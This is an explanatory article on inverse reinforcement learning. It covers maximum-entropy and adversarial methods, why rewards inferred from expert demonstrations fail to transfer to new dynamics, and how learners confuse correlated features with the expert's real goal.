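# Inferring rewards from expert demonstrations: why they fail in new conditions, and how learners confuse features

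## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes an expert and infers a reward function. This function gives situations and actions numerical scores under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, or close to it. A robot or clinical software can then plan its own behaviour to score well. Engineers use IRL because showing a task is often easier than writing its goal as a formula. But a reward that fits every demonstration can still produce bad behaviour later.

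Suppose someone guides a robot arm as it carries a mug of coffee across a desk, and each time steers it wide of an open laptop. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses this case to show how a robot can infer "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. Both rules fit these demonstrations equally well, because the arm always holds coffee and the laptop is the only electronic device present. But a robot that learned to avoid laptops would take a needless detour around one when carrying a dry notebook, and would carry coffee straight over a phone. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single demonstration of a similar mug handover also fits "stay close to the person", or even a preference for curved paths.

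### The decision problem behind a demonstration

Most work on IRL describes the expert's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the standard definition, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, here the positions and orientations of the arm, the laptop, the table and the person;
- a set of actions $A$, here the movements that the arm can make;
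- the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$, a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and its value is the discounted reward it collects on average, $V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$. An optimal policy has the highest value. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given the reward, whereas IRL searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrations, usually with the dynamics known.

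To keep the search manageable, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable properties of the situation and $w$ holds their weights. Hwang and colleagues simulated people with preferences over five features of the handover: the mug's orientation and the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each weight could be positive, negative or zero. Even these three options give $3^5 - 1 = 242$ different preferences, excluding the case where every weight is zero.

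### Copying the expert or inferring the aim

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's behaviour without inferring a reward. It uses the demonstrations to fit a function that predicts the expert's action in each state. The method is simple and often works, but small errors add up, because one slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state the expert never visited, where the next prediction is worse. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a well-known fix called DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right actions for the states that the learner's own policy reaches. This helps with the accumulated errors in the training environment, but in a new environment the expert would have to start labelling again.

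Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction where the expert never drove. An IRL system may instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can use this to plan a route through streets the demonstrations never covered. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes the same contrast, using a clone that repeats the expert's choices where the expert has been and picks at random elsewhere. Such a clone can behave meaninglessly in a changed environment, even from the same starting state, and may break any constraint the new environment imposes.

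The classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Ng and Russell call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi trace the reasoning to Stuart Russell, who argued that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy unusable, while the expert's preferences stay the same, so the robot can keep the reward and plan again.

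The argument holds for the expert's true reward, but it may not hold for an inferred one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, says that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than local congestion, the opportunities in one city or a quirk of the sensors. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations under one fixed set of dynamics only partly determine it.

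### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Human experts are inconsistent, so there may be no informative reward that makes all their demonstrations optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with this by modelling the expert as someone who usually chooses trajectories with high reward. Many later methods build on this approach.

Ziebart and colleagues began from a result by Abbeel and Ng. Let $f(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tilde f$ be the average of those totals over the demonstrations. If the reward is linear in the features, a learner whose trajectories also average $\tilde f$ gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. However, many probability distributions over trajectories have that average. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest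 entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it favors some trajectories over others only as much as matching the average requires.

The formula follows in two steps. The aim is to maximise $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ while keeping $\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. Attaching a vector of multipliers $w$ to the feature constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log p(\tau) = w^{\top} f(\tau) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

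$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^{\top} f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w^{\top} f(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, so $w^{\top} f(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72.

What remains is to find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood is $L(w) = w^{\top}\tilde f - \log Z(w)$. Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ gives the features that the model itself expects, so

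$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's. A feature's weight goes up if the expert's paths score higher on it than the model's do, and down if they score lower. The process stops when the averages match. A large problem has too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end states to compute the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to compute how often the model visits each state.

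Two paths are enough to see it work. Let the detour around the laptop have reward 1 and the straight line over it reward 0. The model gives the detour a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 2.72/3.72$, or about 0.73, and the straight line about 0.27. Only the difference matters: rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same numbers. Now let the reward be a weight $w$ times a feature that equals 1 on the detour and 0 on the straight line, and suppose the expert took the detour nine times out of ten. At $w=1$ the gradient is $0.90 - 0.73 = 0.17$, so the weight rises, and it settles at $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the model also takes the detour nine times in ten. (Had the expert taken it every time, no finite weight would match, and the learner would need a penalty on large weights to stop the climb.)

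If the reward includes a feature for each reading of the mug demonstrations, "clear of the laptop" and "liquid clear of electronics", the learner can't determine how to divide the weight between them. The two features have the same values on both paths, so their gradients are identical at every step. Weights of 2.2 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 0 and 2.2, or 1.1 and 1.1, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the learner choose among them.

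The simple formula is exact only when the result of each action is certain. When results are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities and assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa and colleagues count this approximation among the method's main theoretical drawbacks and note that a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, addresses it.

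Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's. The fastest route shared 72.4%, and the route from the best competing model, which scores one action at a time, shared 77.7%, only slightly less than the method's. The test trips used the same road network as the training trips, so the experiment supports prediction for new destinations in a familiar city but does not test the method in an unfamiliar one.

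### Learning from comparisons

Some of the best evidence on how learned rewards fail comes from preference learning, where a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that the person prefers $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$ as

$$P(\tau_A \prec \tau_B) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, this gives the same 0.73 as before. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a comparison as a noisy choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration as a noisy choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. They also multiply the reward by a coefficient $\beta$ that represents how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta = 5$, the person chooses the better of our two paths more than 99% of the time.

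Comparisons and demonstrations share a formula, which is a good reason to expect lessons from one to carry over to the other. A comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can rule out far more rewards. But with a demonstration, the learner has to guess which alternatives the expert considered, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

### Three ways conditions can change

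Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those that come later. Three forms matter for learned rewards, and a method that handles one may not help with the others.

The dynamics can change while the task stays the same. The mug is heavier, say, or the desk is slippery, and a familiar movement now ends somewhere else. Villin and colleagues measure transfer under such a change by finding the best policy for the learned reward $r$ in the new dynamics $P$, and scoring it by the expert's reward $r^{E}$:

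$$\text{loss}(r, P) = V^{\star}_P(r^{E}) - V^{\pi_P(r)}_P(r^{E}).$$

The first term is the best achievable score there, and the second is the score obtained by optimizing the learned reward. The difference is small when the reward transfers well.

The features or objects can change instead. The arm moves as before, but the desk now holds a phone, or the robot has to handle an object it has never seen. Amin and colleagues distinguish two failures. The robot may have learned the wrong rule, as with "avoid laptops", or it may have learned a reward that is right for the training objects but gives arbitrary scores to new ones. For example, after demonstrations of packing a paintbrush for an art class, the score for modelling clay could be anything.

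A policy that optimises the learned reward can also move away from the demonstrated situations, even if the environment hasn't changed. Suppose the demonstrated paths passed between 20 and 40 centimetres from the laptop, and the learner inferred that more distance is always better. The highest-scoring behaviour may then be to hold the mug at the far end of the arm's reach and never deliver it. No demonstration shows this behaviour, so none could correct the error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern in simulated robots that learned from preferences. Optimisation drove the policies away from the training data, to places where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

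### Causes and correlates

"Avoid laptops" predicts the expert's paths but isn't the reason the expert takes them. Researchers describe this distinction using terms from causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second.

In a causal diagram of one possible path across the desk, arrows lead from the path to "liquid near electronics", then to the reward, and then to whether the expert chooses that path. Another arrow leads from the path to "arm near laptop", which has no outgoing arrows. "Liquid near electronics" is a causal feature because the true reward depends on it. "Arm near laptop" is a distractor feature. It correlates with the reward because both depend on the path, but it doesn't affect the reward. Tien and colleagues, who call such features nuisance variables, add that the correlation can also come from how the data were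 collected. Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on the distractor because the two features always vary together in the data.

An intervention changes one part of the diagram from outside and leaves the rest to work as before. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) defines it as a modification of the mechanism that produces a variable. If the arm carries a dry sponge instead of coffee, paths still differ in how close the arm comes to the laptop, but none brings liquid near it. An expert who cares only about spills now takes the straight line. The learner learns more from one such demonstration than from a hundred more trips with coffee.

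A confounder is a variable that affects two others, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. It misleads a learner most when the learner cannot observe it. Suppose the expert notices that the mug's lid is loose, but the robot's sensors do not detect lids. The loose lid makes the expert take the detour and also makes a spill more likely, so it is a hidden confounder of the action and its outcome. The recorded data may then show more spills on detours than on straight paths, and a learner that judged paths by their results would infer that the careful route causes spills.

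## Why one environment cannot settle what the expert wants

Even when the learner observes everything the expert observes, demonstrations can leave the reward undecided. Suppose the learner watches the expert act in one environment forever. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the learner can then recover the policy by counting, because the share of visits to a state on which the expert takes an action converges to that action's probability. The learner can recover the dynamics in the same way. This eliminates sampling error, but the learner must still solve for the rewards that would produce exactly this policy.

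If the expert always takes a best action, far too many rewards would explain its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits, because every action is then equally good. So does a reward that gives any positive amount for the expert's action in each state and nothing for the others. The problem is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems, and connect it to the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people's decision rules shift when a government changes its policy. To predict behaviour under the new policy, an economist needs to know the rewards people actually face, not just a pattern that fits their old behaviour.

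The maximum-entropy model rules out the simplest of these solutions, a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, the model predicts that the expert chooses actions at random, which does not match an expert who favours some actions. Many other wrong rewards still fit the demonstrations.

### Potential shaping

Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping changes the reward to

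$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms work like a loan. An action that leads to a state with a high potential brings an advance of $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the next action, taken from that state, costs $\Phi(s')$. Since the cost arrives one step later, discounting shrinks it to the size of the advance and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory only the first cost remains:

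$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's total reward from a given start falls by this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this invariance is a problem for transfer. The expectation in the formula uses the training dynamics $T$, so if a learner stores one number for each state and action, that number depends on where the action led in training. If the action later leads somewhere else, the robot still receives the amount added for the old destination but loses the amount subtracted on leaving the new one, and the two no longer cancel.

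Suppose a robot guides a patient's arm from a start state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving left leads to state L and earns 1. Moving right leads to state R and earns 0, perhaps because that movement strains the shoulder. Leaving L or R earns 0 and ends the episode. If $\Phi(R) = 10$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere, the shaped reward is still 1 for moving left, but it is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for moving right and $-10$ for leaving R. Now suppose a change, perhaps in the position of a support, makes moving right lead to L as well.

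| Movement | Total true reward | Total shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, in training | 1 | 1 |
| Right, in training | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Left, after the change | 1 | 1 |
| Right, after the change | 0 | 9 |

In training, an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model moves left 73% of the time under either reward, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two rewards. After the change, a robot using the same model with the shaped reward moves right more than 99.9% of the time. It gets the early reward for reaching R without having to leave R, and it strains the shoulder on almost every attempt.

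Fu and colleagues give a version in which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The agent earns 1 for returning from a good state A and loses 1 for returning from a bad state B, but the learner credits these amounts to the actions that lead to those states. If the two actions then swap destinations, the agent goes to B every time, and its losses grow without limit.

### How much one expert leaves open

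Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards survive when the expert is entropy-regularised. Such an expert maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied choices, with a coefficient $\lambda$, the temperature, that sets the size of the bonus. The expert takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. If $V(s)$ is the expert's value from state $s$, bonus included, the policy satisfies

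$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

which rearranges to

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Demonstrations reveal the first term on the right but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing $V$ with any function of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, and that no other rewards produce it. Switching from one such function to another is potential shaping. The ambiguity arises because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

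With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100, one per state, remain free. Setting $V$ to zero gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which scores each action by how often the expert took it. This is close to a behavioural clone written as a reward, and it fits the data as well as the true reward does.

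*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people make sequences of discrete choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward is also unconstrained on events that the expert's policy never produces.

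Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data, including comparisons of trajectories, leave undetermined about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring these results together and let the reward depend on the outcome $s'$ as well as on the state and action. This leaves the reward undetermined in another way, which they call $S'$-redistribution, because the rewards of an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same.

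Suppose a movement spills coffee 10% of the time, and the true reward is −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise. The movement's expected reward is −1. A reward of +80 for a spill and −10 for a clean delivery also averages $8 - 9 = -1$, so the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well. On a slippery desk, where the movement spills 20% of the time, the true average falls to −2 and the second rises to $16 - 8 = +8$. For any two different spill probabilities, some pair of outcome rewards gives the right average under the first and any chosen average under the second. So wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the demonstrations alone do not constrain the action's expected reward.

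This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate prove that if an expert follows the entropy-regularised model or the similar Boltzmann-rational model, every reward that fits the expert's policy ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true reward. If the expert never errs, the data determine the best policy but usually not the ranking of the others, because perfect choices don't show how bad the rejected ones were. Skalse and Abate find no comparable guarantee for new environments.

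Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that a learner must know the reward up to an added constant for it to transfer exactly to a full range of dynamics, meaning one that includes every small change around some starting point. Their 2024 paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that under certain conditions, a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. That may cover a slightly heavier mug, but it gives no assurance for a rearranged kitchen.

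### Rewards that depend on the state alone

One way to close the gap is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, $r(s)$. All actions in a state then pay the same immediately, so if the expert favours one, the reason must be where it leads. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the reward drops out of the comparison:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]\Big).$$

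Everything on the left is known, so each comparison gives a linear equation in the unknown values. With enough of them the learner can solve for $V$ up to a constant, and then for the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this works exactly when the actions differ enough in their effects that only constant functions satisfy every equation with the left side set to zero. (Two experts who differ only in how they discount the future identify a general reward under the same condition, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.)

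When each action has a deterministic outcome, the condition is simple. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The reward is identifiable if chains of these links connect all the states.

A robot that must alternate between picking up and putting down fails this test, because it can never choose whether its hand will be full or empty next. Adding 9 to the reward in every empty-handed state and subtracting 10 in every full-handed state does not change its behaviour, since $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. But if a new workplace lets the robot stand idle with an empty hand, it can collect the extra 9 at every step.

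The assumption that reward depends only on the state can also be false. In the arm example, the true reward depends on the movement. A state-only learner who sees the expert move left 73% of the time infers that L is worth $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ more than R. The state-only assumption rules out the shaped reward, which assigns different values to two actions in one state. After the change, both movements lead to L, so the learner is indifferent and strains the shoulder half the time. This failure is milder than the previous one, but experts often care about properties of actions, such as effort, jerky motion and the dose of a drug.

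### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues turned the state-only idea into a method for large problems, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner's policy improves by producing steps that the discriminator takes for the expert's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

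$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Training ends, in theory, when the policy matches the expert's and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. At that point $e^{f}$ equals the expert's action probability, so an unrestricted $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is the clone-like reward from the counting argument, with $\lambda = 1$, and Fu and colleagues warn that it may only encourage imitation in a new environment. They therefore split $f$ into two parts:

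$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The second network, $h$, is meant to absorb the shaping, and the learner keeps only $g$ as the reward. If dynamics are deterministic, the logarithm of the expert's policy equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form. When the links described above connect all the states, the terms in $s$ and $s'$ can be matched separately, so $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

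The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and linked, and that training reaches its ideal end point. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats these conditions and notes that $f$ as a whole must still depend on the action or the next state, because otherwise it could not represent the ideal discriminator.

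Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The version whose $g$ depended only on the state recovered the true reward and planned optimally after the transition probabilities changed. A version whose $g$ could also depend on the action did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

Two simulated control tasks were harder. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the way around a wall was on the left in training but on the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the test shrank and disabled two of its legs. The comparison included GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that scores whole trajectories, and GAIL, which copies the expert's policy and keeps no reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports these average scores over five runs, where higher is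 better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Optimising the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The other methods tended to push the point along the old route, which was now blocked. The ant with the state-only reward turned around and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations, while the other ants failed to move forward. Even so, it scored only 41% as much as an ant with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states isn't sufficient on its own, since GAN-GCL had the same restriction and failed. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL learned poorly even in the original tasks.

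Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. In ordinary imitation of a running "half-cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward, about level with the expert's 1,811, but 892 with a state-only one. One likely reason is that the standard version of this task penalises large control forces, which are properties of the action.

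Later papers criticised both the theory and the results. Cao and colleagues found the linking condition imprecise about the role of actions. They describe an expert who has only one action, in an environment where chance can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but watching the expert reveals nothing about what it wants because it has no choices to make. They instead require either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, enough actions with distinct effects to cover the possible next states.

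Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give their own three-state counterexample. Once the process reaches either of the two end states, it stays there. From the middle state, it moves to any of the three with equal probability. The states are linked, but Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward. They replace the linking condition with a condition on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. This condition also fails for the one-action expert, whose matrix has the required rank even though the demonstrations are uninformative. The condition from Cao and colleagues, which treats each action separately, is safer to use.

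Several groups had also reported that AIRL transferred poorly after they replaced its original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient algorithm. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SAC's entropy bonus. In their analysis, the bonus adds a term to the learned reward, the average log-probability of the next action, which depends on the training dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an optimiser that lacks the bonus and using SAC only to plan with that reward in the new environment. If they are right, some of the poor results are due more to the optimiser than to AIRL, but a user must choose the right optimiser before knowing what the new environment looks like.

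### Wrong assumptions about the expert

So far the learner has known how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. In practice, it has to assume a model of this process, and the model is usually wrong. Standard methods treat people as optimal or noisily optimal, with a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate describe behavioural research suggesting that people are often sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, so their preference between two future rewards can reverse as both get closer.

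Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much such errors distort the inferred reward. Ordinary distance between rewards is misleading, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. So they remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, scale each reward to the same length, and then measure the distance. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. A model of the expert is robust to an error if every reward the learner could infer is within a chosen distance of the true reward.

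An error in the assumed temperature is mostly harmless. The entropy-regularised policy depends only on the ratio $r/\lambda$, so a learner who assumes twice the true temperature infers a reward twice as large, and the ranking stays the same. The scale matters, however, if the robot's own randomness counts as part of its performance. Villin and colleagues measure transfer this way and find an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

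*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that any model of the expert that is insensitive to potential shaping is not robust to a wrong discount factor. In the arm example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the right value is 0.89. With $\Phi(R) = 200$, the shaped reward is 180 for moving right and −200 for leaving R. At 0.90 the −200 is discounted to −180, so the two cancel and the learner cannot exclude this reward function. At 0.89 it is discounted to −178, so the total for moving right is $180 - 178 = 2$, which beats the 1 for moving left.

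Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics cause the same kind of problem through redistribution. If the learner believes that a movement spills coffee 10% of the time and the true rate is 20%, the spill-loving reward looks equivalent to the real one even without a move to a new desk. The 2022 paper proves that a model insensitive to redistribution is not robust to such an error, and suggests that its results on discounting and dynamics should cover most natural models.

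These theorems hold for the standard models of the expert and for an error of any size, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. But they concern the worst case. A model fails the test if a single bad reward fits, and the bad rewards can be extreme. With an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, reversing the choice of movement took a potential of 200, when the reward at stake was 1. A learner that limits the size of its rewards would never infer one this large, and the local guarantee from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour relies on a limit like this. The theorems show that a nearly correct model is not guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward, but not that large errors are typical.

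Experiments suggest that the inferred reward has large errors when the assumed model of the expert's behaviour is wrong, and smaller errors as the model becomes more accurate. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that found this pattern after trying many models from behavioural psychology.

A learner cannot identify both the expert's reward and the expert's biases from demonstrations alone. For example, a person who always picks the worst action under the reward $-r$ behaves exactly like one who always picks the best action under $r$. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that degenerate answers remain possible even if the learner looks for the simplest combination of reward and decision process.

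## How learners mistake accompanying features for the goal

Causal confusion can mislead a robot when features appear in a new combination, even if the dynamics stay the same, whereas potential shaping misleads it only after the dynamics change. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward for redness explains these choices just as well as a reward for size does.

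### Two boxes

Suppose the learner codes the difference in size between the boxes as 1 and the difference in colour as 2. The codes are only units of measurement, and colour might get the larger number because the camera registers it more strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert takes the large red box with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{\text{size}} + 2w_{\text{colour}})}}.$$

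The likelihood depends only on the sum $w_{\text{size}} + 2w_{\text{colour}}$. The weights $(w_{\text{size}}, w_{\text{colour}})$ can be $(5, 0)$, $(0, 2.5)$ or $(1, 2)$ and this sum is still 5, so each pair gives the expert's choice a probability of 99.3%. Only $(5, 0)$ matches what the expert wants.

Because the expert never deviates, the learner again needs a penalty on large weights, which also breaks the tie. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 25 for weights of 5 and 0, 6.25 for 0 and 2.5, and 5 for 1 and 2. That is the smallest penalty for any weights with the same weighted sum, so the learner chooses weights in the ratio 1 to 2.

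Now the robot has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one. Relative to the small box, the large box still gains 1 point for size but loses 4 for colour, so the difference in score is $1 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = -3$. The robot's arm works exactly as it did in training, but the robot picks the small red box 95% of the time, and the toys don't fit.

If the codes are $a$ for size and $b$ for colour, the weights are proportional to $a$ and $b$, and the large blue box's score is proportional to $a^2 - b^2$. The robot picks the right box if size has the larger code and the wrong box if colour does. The expert's reason for choosing doesn't enter the calculation. Other common ways of fitting the weights don't help. Gradient ascent from zero without a penalty adds a multiple of (1, 2) at every step, so the weights stay in the same proportion. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights,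 which engineers often use to find the few features that matter, puts all the weight on colour.

A few counterexamples may not be enough either. Suppose that in a share $q$ of the demonstrations the expert takes a large blue box over a small red one. If the penalty is very weak, even a small share of these moves the weight to size, the only feature that explains every choice. If the penalty is very strong, the weights are proportional to the average feature differences, which are 1 for size and $2(1-2q)$ for colour. The score of the large blue box is then proportional to $8q - 3$, so the robot still picks the wrong box unless counterexamples make up more than 37.5% of the data.

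A neural network has no hand-set codes, but how easily it can read a feature from its input plays a similar role. Hwang and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They trained a standard preference-based reward on each task, then measured how often it scored the correct trajectory higher, before and after swapping the colours.

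| Task | Numerical input: training colours | Numerical input: swapped | Camera images: training colours | Camera images: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

The image-based reward for pulling scored below the 50% expected by chance, so it favoured the wrong cube more often than the right one. On every task, scores fell more with images, in which colour is easier to detect than size. With numerical input, the score for pushing hardly fell, which shows that a perfect correlation can cause confusion but doesn't always. A version trained on two tasks at once improved only marginally when the number of comparisons of the same kind rose from 200 to 2,000 per task.

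### The brake light

Research on causal confusion in learning from experts began with behavioural cloning. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is trained on images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the second on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car brakes.

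Extra information that reveals the driver's last action makes the learner drive worse because it predicts the next action so well. A driver who is braking now is usually still braking a fraction of a second later. If the driver changes pedals once every 50 time steps, the rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 98% of the recorded actions. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the throttle open never brakes. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the same driver produced them and the correlation holds there too.

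*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) distinguishes what a driver is doing when the brake light is on (almost certainly braking) from what the driver would do if someone else switched the light on (probably nothing). Cloning estimates the probability that the driver is braking when the light is on. But a car that drives itself also changes what its camera sees, so it needs an estimate of how the driver would respond to those changes.

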